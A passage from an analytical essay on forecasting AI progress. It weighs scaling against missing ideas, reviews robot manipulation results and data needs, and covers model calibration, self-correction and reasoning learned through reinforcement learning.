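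Patel uses this argument to claim that robotics is fundamentally "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". People need very little training to do useful work by controlling current robots. He therefore thinks a machine that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Because nobody has built one, developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

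He is right that the experiment shows the hardware is good enough, at least for tasks that operators have actually done. For those tasks, the obstacle is in the controller. But the experiment doesn't show that more data can't remove it. The operators' "very little training" came on top of decades of practice with onions and drawers. A robot model trained on an enormous amount of other kitchen work might also need little practice with a new pair of arms. Visiting a thousand homes is tedious, but if it works and a company can pay for it, the obstacle is an engineering shortfall.

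Failures are harder to interpret. If the operator can't peel garlic, the robot's fingers may be too clumsy, or the equipment may not transmit touch to the operator.

The same method works for software. Suppose an agent keeps ordering the wrong cream. If it gets the order right once Ana writes down which brands she likes, it lacked her knowledge, not shopping skill. An experimenter can also keep the model but replace the robot with Ana's cousin, who follows the model's instructions exactly. If the lentils still burn, giving the robot better hands would not have prevented it.

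### Does the skill carry over to cases nobody trained for?

Marcus describes a Tesla on autopilot that drove straight towards a worker carrying a stop sign and slowed only when the driver intervened. He says the system could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but not the unfamiliar combination. One incident can't establish the cause, but it illustrates the worry that skill may not carry over to new situations. If it doesn't, developers have to handle separately each of the many new cases that come up in ordinary life.

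Patel recounts a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and next week she'll have some other small task specific to the laboratory. Each task is an engineering shortfall on its own, since a developer could train a model for it. But her job consists of hundreds of these tasks, and building a training program for each would cost more than employing her.

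One reader commented on the essay that a large group of AI agents could build those training programs themselves. The agents might need a thousand times more data than a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, the group could still learn a new job faster. This is a good answer for jobs that many people do in similar ways. It works less well for winning a war, which the reader named as an exception, because there aren't thousands of wars for the copies to learn from. Ana's sticky drawer presents the same problem, because there is only one.

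Testing whether skills carry over to new problems requires care, because developers rarely know everything their training data contained. A model may appear to solve a new problem when it has seen a near copy, and tests such as the ARC-AGI puzzles are carefully designed to prevent this. A fair test of a kitchen robot would place it in homes its makers had never entered and count how many it could work in without further training.

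### Where the line falls depends on who is paying

Suppose a robot cost $10 million to train, and its error rate has to halve before anyone will buy it. If the scaling exponent is 0.3, the next training run will cost about $100 million at today's prices. A large technology company can raise that much but the university laboratory that built the robot can't, so only the company can treat the same obstacle as an engineering shortfall.

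If the exponent is 0.05, one run would cost about $10 trillion. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Computing would have to become more than 30 times cheaper for a full year of that investment to pay for one run. At today's prices, this obstacle would be a conceptual gap for everyone. If computing became cheap enough, it would become an engineering shortfall, even without any new ideas about robots.

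Budgets have grown this much before. The most ambitious AI project of the 1980s was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which received roughly $500 million over a decade. The $300 billion that the companies were investing each year is about 600 times that total. Many things that the builders of Cyc could not afford are now routine, so anyone who concludes that an obstacle needs a new idea should say what budget and year they are assuming.

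### The Winograd schemas

A famous diagnosis from 2010 shows how such verdicts can go wrong. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to require common sense, and Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell what became of it. Here is his best-known example:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.*

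Asked what is too large, any adult answers "the trophy", or "the suitcase" if "small" replaces "large". The test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" does no better than guessing, which gets 50%. Levesque and his colleagues assumed that a machine would have to know something about objects and containers, as people do.

In 2016 it looked very much as though an idea was missing, because no system had done the task. Six systems entered the only competition ever held, and the best scored 58% on 60 problems. Most of the others contained just the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

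Three years later, language models had passed the test. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1%, in 2018, as the first better-than-chance score on the original collection. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. Both teams started with a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text and trained it further on sentences of this type, without giving it rules about things like suitcases.

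The pessimists of 2010 were right that the methods of the day were inadequate. The models that succeeded used large-scale pretraining and the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But the pessimists misidentified what was missing, because they inferred it from how people solve the problem. Kocijan and colleagues now warn against assuming that a machine must use the same method as a person. Anyone who concluded in 2016 that the problem would take decades because it required a new idea would have greatly overestimated the time needed.

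It is less clear how much common sense the winning models had. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a 2011 email that the challenge would attract clever tricks but bring no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and two of the test's creators, judged in 2022 that he had been right. They cite researchers who attributed part of the models' success to lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences and overlap with the training text. Scores dropped significantly when the researchers corrected for these. But the researchers studied models trained specially for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues concede that the analysis doesn't apply to later models that succeeded without such training.

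Later results favour the language models. By 2025, GPT-5 scored close to full marks for general knowledge, which includes common sense, in the ten-ability profile. The same line of development therefore reached much of the larger target, or at least the part that written questions can test. This success may not extend to common sense about physical situations, such as a pan that is about to boil over.

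This is only one case, and people tell it because AI passed the test so quickly, so it can't show how often researchers find a missing idea within three years.

### Is scaling enough?

Researchers who think that scaling known methods will suffice point to power laws that have held across several orders of magnitude. Nobody has given a principled reason why these laws should fail at any particular size. A single training recipe has also produced competence in coding, mathematics, medicine and much else, which suggests that the models are learning something general. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument in a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction and checked by its human authors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, adds that models good at coding and research will help build their successors. In January 2026 he expected models to reach the level of Nobel laureates in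 several fields within one to two years.

The breadth of skill is the stronger half of this case, because the critics of ten years ago did not expect it. The power laws are weaker evidence. They show that prediction will keep improving, but they do not show that better prediction of text leads to physical dexterity.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI may take "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates are continual learning, selective memory, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He granted that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. He is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of the final system, but unsure whether they will be all of it.

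His reasons come partly from how current models fail. In February 2026, he pointed out that systems able to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make elementary mistakes on questions worded a certain way, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Human experts don't normally make such mistakes in their own subject. He has also said that scaling still brings gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at first, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

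Even so, Hassabis expects AGI soon. In February he spoke of five to eight years. By October he was saying it could arrive by 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), although his company still had several technical limits to overcome. He runs a company that sells AI, which may bias his forecast. He also defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, which does not directly include physical dexterity. But his position is coherent, because someone can believe that ideas are missing and also that thousands of well-funded researchers will find them within a few years.

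Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the networks behind modern AI, thinks the approach itself is wrong. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Fortune reported his view that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his argument, a system that produces text piece by piece has no world model (a learned predictor of how its surroundings will change), no contact with the physical world and no real ability to plan. His alternative learns by watching and predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next. For a pan of lentils, it would predict that the foam is about to spill over without trying to predict every bubble.

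Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also rejects language models as the route to general AI, but for a different reason. He thinks a machine has to learn from the results of its own actions, which it can't do by imitating what people have written.

Marcus objects that deep learning, the training of large networks on examples, picks up superficial patterns. He argues that the networks then fail in unusual circumstances and that their results are hard to combine with memory and reasoning. He wants systems that learn and reason at the same time. His 2022 article listed specific failures that can be checked against later systems. One was that GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic, but three years later GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the ten-ability profile. His general complaint has held up better than that example. Hassabis, who disagrees with him about almost everything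 else, still describes today's systems as inconsistent.

LeCun's argument is strongest for physical work, where text is a poor substitute for watching and touching. It is weaker when applied to everything language models might do, because they have repeatedly learned things that critics said text could not teach. Current agents also no longer work from text alone. A developer can give a language model cameras, a separate system for movement and a file for notes, and critics and optimists might disagree about whether the result still counts as the old approach.

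Sarma and colleagues suggest that more of this question could be settled by seeing how models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle long, unfamiliar problems involving cause and effect. Scores on familiar tests can't settle it, because both sides expect them to keep rising. Robust performance on the unfamiliar problems would greatly strengthen the case for scaling, while continued brittleness despite the extra computing would do the same for the case that there is a conceptual gap.

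### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Companies train the largest models, so the people closest to that work were a minority. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the questions on AGI drew similar shares, the 76% figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger views than those who skipped them.

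The wording of the survey question matters even more than the sample. The question covers all current approaches, not only language models, but it is limited to scaling them up, which is narrower than using known methods. A researcher who thinks AGI will come from combining a language model with an existing memory technique could honestly answer "very unlikely", even though the obstacle would be an engineering shortfall. Hassabis could give the same answer and still expect AGI by 2029.

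## Judging physical agility

To help Ana cook, a robot has to reach the kitchen and use its hands. Roboticists call the first skill locomotion and the second manipulation. Robots have improved much faster at locomotion than at manipulation, so a video of a robot doing a backflip is poor evidence that it could peel an onion.

### Walking is ahead of handling things

In April 2025 a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about 2 hours and 40 minutes, with a few battery changes. Developers mostly use simulation to train such robots to walk, because thousands of copies can run at once and a fall does no damage. A program can score each attempt by how far the copy gets. The physics is fairly simple, because usually only the feet touch anything. Developers randomly vary the friction, the slope and the robot's weight, and the resulting controller often works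 on a real robot too.

Handling objects is harder to simulate. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. It includes real tasks partly because simulation can't fully reproduce contact between objects, motor errors and camera noise. A wet onion, for example, slips and its skin tears, and a robot gains little from practising in a simulator that doesn't get this roughly right.

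Laboratories can now get a ready-made controller that keeps a humanoid robot balanced, but not one that can do chores. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid that they had fitted with simple grippers. People wearing a virtual-reality headset first steered the robot through five tasks, 100 times each, while a ready-made controller coordinated its whole body. The researchers then trained models on those recordings. No model completed any of the five tasks, and the models' average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. Since people had demonstrated the tasks with the same robot, the failures were mostly due to the models.

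### From camera images to motor commands

Most general-purpose robot controllers are now *vision-language-action models*, which take in images and an instruction and output movements. Developers usually start with a language model that can also process images, then train it on recordings of robots at work. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe one such model in detail. The model, also called π0.7, comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco. Suppose Ana asks a robot running π0.7 to put the onion in the pot.

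1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images of the present moment and the last few seconds. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
2. A planning model turns the request into a small next step, such as "pick up the onion".
3. Optionally, an image generator produces a picture of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, with the onion in the gripper.
4. The main network, with about 4 billion weights, processes all of this. A smaller network attached to it outputs 50 successive target positions for the arms. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
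5. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target. After 15 or 25 of the 50 steps, the robot switches to a new sequence based on fresh images.

The robot therefore updates its movements two or three times a second. That is fast enough to pick up an onion, but catching one that rolls off the worktop is difficult.

The smaller network has to handle tasks that can be done well in many ways. If half the people in the recordings reached around the left of the pan and half around the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the pan. Developers avoid this with flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω* to get *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*, where *τ* is between 0 and 1, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the movement. When the robot acts, the network starts from pure noise and follows that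 direction in five steps. Depending on the noise, the hand may go around the left or the right of the pan, but it rarely ends up in between.

### Demonstrations, simulation and the robot's own attempts

Training starts with demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements more probable, given the images that came before them. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes to train a predecessor of π0.7. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks, and images and questions from the web.

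Black and colleagues left out parts of the other material to find out what it contributed. Without the recordings from other robots, the model did much worse at tidying. Leaving out the web material made no clear difference to tidying, but the model had more trouble picking out kinds of objects that its robot recordings didn't include. So a robot can use web material to learn what an object is, and recordings from a different robot to learn how to grip it.

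A model that learns by imitation, though, sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because skilled operators rarely get into the situations that a clumsy model does. Simulation can easily provide extra practice, within the limits that Chen and colleagues describe. The robot's own attempts are more realistic but harder to collect. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it can't continue, so a person often has to supervise and reset the scene.

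In November 2025, according to its list of releases, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to improve the success rate and output of a model called π*0.6 on real tasks. It then trained π0.7 on recordings of π*0.6's attempts and many others, including failures. Each recording carried labels for speed, quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and mistakes, which let developers use failures they would otherwise have thrown away. At run time, the robot's instructions include "quality 5, no mistakes" and a demanding speed. When Ai and colleagues added worse recordings in a laundry-folding test, a model trained with these labels kept improving, while a model trained without them could get worse.

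### How well do the robots do?

Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight short tasks, after training on at most 100 demonstrations of each. Later that year, Stanford researchers ran the BEHAVIOR challenge, which set 50 household tasks in simulated homes and supplied 200 demonstrations of each. The table compares these results with those of the Physical Intelligence models and the humanoid test.

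| System | Setting | Who ran the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Tidying in three real homes that were not in its training data, 10 trials per task | Its developer | Consistent success on tasks of 2 to 5 minutes |
| π0.7 | Tasks it had trained on | Its developer | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or known tasks on a new robot | Its developer | 60–80% |
| Gemini Robotics | Short tasks, up to 100 demonstrations each | Its developer | Above 70% on seven of eight |
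| BEHAVIOR winner, adapted from π0.5 | Simulated homes, 200 demonstrations per task | Organisers | 26%, counting partial progress |
| Several models on the G1 humanoid | Five tasks, 100 demonstrations each | Outside researchers | None completed |

Robot developers report much better results than outside testers do. The tests use different tasks and robots, so the gap doesn't show that developers exaggerate. But developers choose tasks that suit their robots, and the tasks in a customer's home won't be chosen that way.

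The π0.5 tests are good evidence that an unfamiliar room barely affects the model's performance on tasks such as putting dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket. In mock homes built for testing, it did about as well as a version that had also trained on recordings from those same rooms. The evidence about unfamiliar tasks is weaker. Ai and colleagues say their training data is now so varied that they can't be sure which tasks are really new. They also say that simply asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work. A person first had to talk it through steps such as "open the air fryer", which they could do without using their hands. The developers could then train the planning model on those spoken instructions, after which the robot could do such tasks alone.

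A success rate of 80% is still low for cooking. If making soup took five such tasks in a row, the robot would finish the soup only 33% of the time.

In one test, π0.7 folded shirts on a large industrial robot that it had never used for laundry, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, steering the same robot through the task for the first time, managed 80.6%. The model therefore controlled that robot about as well as a skilled person could at first. This is still short of human-level shirt folding, because the operators were working by remote control through a pair of two-fingered grippers, and anyone can fold a shirt more reliably by hand. Ai and colleagues also compared π0.7 with the company's earlier specialised models and found it faster at laundry and at building boxes. Neither comparison measures how long Ana would wait for a robot compared with waiting for her cousin.

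The number of trials also matters. If a robot succeeds in 8 out of 10 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Even 10 out of 10 is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails a quarter of the time will succeed in all 10 trials in about one test out of 18. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

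### A test at 124 sites

In September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran one of the largest independent tests so far, of which the humanoid trials were a small part. Their full-time operators took robot arms to offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories. In each blinded comparison, two AI models attempted the same task at the same site, with the same robot, objects and starting positions. The researchers collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, compared with 612 comparisons in RoboArena, an earlier project of this kind.

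All the systems struggled to complete tasks reliably. More surprisingly, three general-purpose AI agents did about as well as five models built to control robots. This could mean that ordinary language models have learned a lot about movement, or that robot training has so far added less than hoped. When both kinds of system fail often, ranking them can't show which explanation is right.

The rankings also depended heavily on the robot's body. Agreement between the rankings on different robots was only 0.24, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The models that did best without extra training were often not the best after training on 100 demonstrations. Forecasters therefore have reason to be suspicious of any claim that a model is the best "robot brain" unless the robot and the training are specified.

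### Is there enough robot data?

In *Science Robotics* in 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. The 100,000 years (about 877 million hours) is roughly how long a person would need to read the text that a large language model trains on. For example, reading 12 trillion words at 230 words a minute, day and night, would take about 99,000 years.

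No robot developer has close to that much data. The 400 hours of household recordings used to train π0.5 amount to less than 17 days. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a paper on a newer Xiaomi model whose title gives a figure of more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, or about 11 years. Closing the gap would take nearly 9,000 times that amount.

How long that takes depends on the number of robots. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would need 12 years to record 877 million hours, and a million robots working eight hours a day would need less than four months. But nobody will buy a million robots before they are useful, and they may not become useful without the data. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, such as hand-built models of physics and geometry, to make robots good enough for particular jobs. They would then collect data while doing paid work, as package-sorting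 robots and Waymo's driverless taxis do.

A company could also pay for the data. If an operator and a robot together cost $30 an hour, 877 million hours would cost about $26 billion, less than a tenth of what large technology companies were investing in AI infrastructure each year. On that assumption, the gap is an engineering shortfall. Getting enough variety in the data would be harder. At π0.5's average of four hours per home, a company would have to visit about 219 million homes, more than exist in the United States.

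A robot probably doesn't need as many hours of movement data as the hours of reading in Goldberg's comparison. A ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours, half the length of Xiaomi's recordings, and can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. This suggests that what the hours contain, and how well a machine learns from them, matter as much as their number. It doesn't show that 50,000 hours would be enough for a robot, because a child also has the benefit of evolution and chooses what to try next.

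Two experiments support this. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on household recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of examples the same, and performance generally rose with the number of locations. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 got much worse at short unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less harm. So I think the data shortage is real but that 100,000 years greatly overstates it. A company that wants a better kitchen robot should record in new kitchens before it records more in the ones it has already used.

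### Can hands become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most developers are collecting the wrong data. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that robots can't learn human dexterity from video because dexterity depends so much on touch. The palm and fingers of a human hand have about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match, but nearly 30 when her fingertips were numbed.

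He also argues that large networks learned from sound and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and represent them. Touch has no comparable tradition and no enormous public collection of recordings. More video won't provide the missing data, because cameras don't record touch.

Gao and colleagues agree that a camera image may show an object's shape but leave uncertain its weight, its friction and whether the gripper has a firm hold.

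The best reply is that robots can already do a lot without touch. π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions, and it controls grippers with two stiff jaws. Yet it can make espresso, peel vegetables, slice a courgette and turn a shirt inside out. Joint positions also carry some information about force, because an arm that lags behind its target is probably pushing against something. A robot can also nudge an object to see how it responds, as Gao and colleagues suggest. And the person with numb fingertips did light the match, though slowly.

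The numb-finger experiment supports Brooks's argument less than it seems to, because it shows that touch makes a hand faster and surer at a task people can still do by sight. His argument is much stronger for tasks where the fingers block the view or there is nothing to see, such as finding a key at the bottom of a bag, doing up a small button or telling a ripe avocado from a hard one. Some kitchen work is like this, though a robot could avoid much of it by using a camera on its wrist or a different tool. A home care worker who helps someone dress can't avoid such tasks.

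### Learning from video

People have uploaded vast numbers of videos of hands cooking, cleaning and repairing things. A vision-language-action model can't imitate these videos directly because they don't include motor commands. World models, which predict how surroundings will change, offer a way to use them. If a world model can learn from ordinary video how drawers open and towels fold, a robot might need recordings of its own body only to learn which movements produce which changes.

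Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, was an early test on real robots of LeCun's proposal to predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel. Meta first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, with parts hidden for it to fill in. The model then learned how a robot arm's movements change the scene from 62 hours of robot recordings. To move a cup, the system receives a picture of the goal, runs many possible sequences of movements through the model and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture. The arm makes the first movement in the sequence, and the system searches again from the new camera image.

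Meta tried this in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The arms picked up and placed objects in 65–80% of trials. That is impressive after 62 hours of robot data, but the tasks were simple, and each move took about 16 seconds of computing, which is too slow to reach the pan before the lentils boil over.

The image generator in π0.7 is a world model, and a faster network chooses the movements. Physical Intelligence built the generator from an existing image-editing model and trained it further on robot recordings, videos of people and web material. It takes the current camera images and a step such as "open the fridge door", and produces a picture of the scene after that step. The rest of the system then only has to find the movement that leads from one picture to the other. Ai and colleagues found that this part learned significantly faster with such pictures.

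They also tested whether the generated pictures could make up for missing robot data. Their recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never from a microwave to a fridge. When they asked for this reverse task, the pictures were critical to success. The pictures also helped the unfamiliar industrial robot fold shirts. These are narrow tests by the developer, but they are the most direct evidence here that knowledge from images and video can replace some recordings of the task itself.

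Video has not replaced robot data in general. V-JEPA 2 needed a little robot data, and π0.7 used a great deal. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its models, as they grow, become able to learn robot tasks from videos of people, which suggests that the two kinds of data work best together. Video also lacks the touch information that Brooks considers essential.

### How to watch a demonstration video

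In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a person's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's, and Musk then said that the robot could not yet do this by itself. Nothing about the robot's own movements would have revealed it. A viewer who wants to know what a video proves should check a few things:

- Is anyone steering? Only an explicit statement that the robot is working autonomously counts, and it should also say whether a person steps in when something goes wrong or tells it each step. Remote control shows that the body is capable, not the model.
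- Has the maker cut the film or sped it up? A cut can hide a dropped onion. A label such as "4×" means that one minute of film took four minutes.
- How many takes were there? A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.
- Has the robot practised in this room? Nguyen and colleagues recorded their 100 demonstrations per task at the test site with the same robot, and said so. A promotional film rarely does.

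The most informative video of a robot would be long and uncut. It would show the robot doing a job the owner had just chosen, in a home its makers had never visited, and making some mistakes. We would learn more from watching it recover from a mistake than from seeing another perfect performance.

### Which obstacles need a new idea?

Researchers have not settled this. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) says the field has yet to agree even on its core challenges. The judgments in the table are therefore mine, based on the tests in the previous section.

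| Obstacle | Judgment | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and balance | Engineering, and largely done | Controllers are available off the shelf |
| Common chores in unfamiliar rooms | Engineering | Results improved as developers added homes |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Probably engineering | 60–80% success, and spoken coaching works |
| Very high reliability | Engineering in principle, at an unknown price | Robots learn from their own failures, but outside tests find them unreliable |
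| Work done mainly by feel | Possibly conceptual | No large body of touch data and no agreed way to represent it |

Reliability is the entry most likely to make a forecast wrong. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% means cutting failures to a twentieth. If failures fall as a power of the amount of data, this takes 400 times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, and about 22,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.3, which few companies could collect. Practice on the task itself may need far less data. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots did precise tasks faster after reinforcement learning with only a few hours of data. If that also works for long chores in other people's homes, high reliability could come within a few years. But robots will spread slowly if each home needs its own few hours of supervised practice, even though no new idea is needed.

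An experiment could settle much of the question about touch. Developers could train the same robot with and without touch sensors in its fingers, on increasing amounts of data, and test it on buttons, keys in bags and ripe fruit. If the robot without touch kept improving, Brooks would be wrong about what dexterity requires. If only the robot with touch improved, developers would need to build better fingers and record what they feel, which is an expensive engineering problem but not a conceptual one. The case for a conceptual gap would be strong only if both robots stopped improving while people controlling the same hands, with the touch signals relayed to them, could still do the tasks.

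## Judging reflection

A robot with excellent hands can still put sugar in the soup. Whether dinner survives depends on reflection, which covers three abilities that researchers can measure separately:

- knowing how likely one is to be right, such as being only 60% sure that the jar holds salt
- finding one's own errors without outside help, such as realising a minute later that it was sugar
- reporting one's internal states accurately, such as giving the real reason for picking that jar

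An AI helper can't do its job unless it can estimate how likely it is to succeed and notice its own mistakes. Accurate self-reports matter less for the job itself than for helping people decide how far to trust the helper.

### Confidence that matches results

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct. Suppose the helper answers ten of Ana's questions at 90% confidence and gets six right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points on those questions. Even ten answers are good evidence of overconfidence here, because a calibrated helper would get six or fewer right only about once in 78 such sets.

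Overconfidence wastes time. If asking Ana about the jar takes a minute and a ruined soup wastes an hour, the helper should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in sixty. If it estimates a 99% chance of being right, it won't ask. But if it is really right only 60% of the time, not asking wastes an average of 24 minutes per decision.

Besides being calibrated, a helper has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If it gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but Ana can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

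Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and much less closely after the later stages. A reward of one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one doesn't correct this, because a confident wrong answer loses no points. A simple, better reward has the model state a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and subtracts (*c* − *y*)² points, where *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% loses 0.33 points on average, while stating 60% loses 0.24. Stating the true chance always gives the smallest average loss. So where a program can mark the answers, poor calibration is an engineering problem.

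Predicting success at a whole task seems to be harder. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed. All of them were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas people usually have a better idea of how a job will turn out once they are halfway through it.

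### When a second look made things worse

In 2023, asking a model to check its work tended to make its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing the answer for problems and answering again with the review available. In a second version of the experiment, the reviewing stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key.

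| Model and test | First answer | After two self-reviews | Self-review with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier researchers had reported big gains from self-correction because they had used the answer key. It stopped the models from changing answers that were already right, which is the hard part of reviewing. Without it, GPT-3.5 turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. (The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so its 6.5-point drop in maths is only 13 questions.)

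The more accurate a model's first answers are, the better a reviewer must be to improve on them. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *s* the chance that a review spoils a right answer, and *f* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The review changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*f* − *as*. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer that spoils 1% of the right answers has to fix more than 21% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling.

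Having several copies of a model criticise each other didn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found that a debate using nine responses scored 83.0% on the maths test, while a majority vote over nine separate attempts scored 88.2%.

### How models learned to backtrack

The picture changed when developers applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out one recipe in detail:

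1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, reasoning at length before each final answer.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the required format. Nobody marks the reasoning.
3. The program takes each solution's reward, subtracts the average for the group and divides by the group's standard deviation.
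4. The weights change so that solutions with positive results become more likely and those with negative results less likely.

Training scores each of 16 solutions to a problem relative to the others. If 4 are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. When rechecking a step tends to lead to right answers, this procedure makes rechecking more common without anyone asking for it. During training, DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its solutions grew much longer. Partway through one solution, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

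Under this recipe, the model learns nothing about how to solve a problem if all 16 solutions are wrong, because they all get the same reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this happens in 85% of groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about the hardest problems, which most need new ways of reasoning, and argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this difficulty.

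### Was the ability there already?

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model that became R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha!" in its solutions. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues also traced part of the growth in answer length during training to a flaw in the training formula, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its length and so punishes long wrong answers less.

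*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often open models used the word "wait" over the course of their training. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a maths test rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" stayed almost absent, and phrases such as "hold on" didn't replace it. In the open model OLMo-3, "wait" rose from 0.04 to about 4 uses per 1,000 pieces of text during a stage before reinforcement learning, when the developers included examples of written-out reasoning. R1-Zero may have started using "wait" in a similar way, since DeepSeek says that some web pages in its training text contained answers from OpenAI's models.

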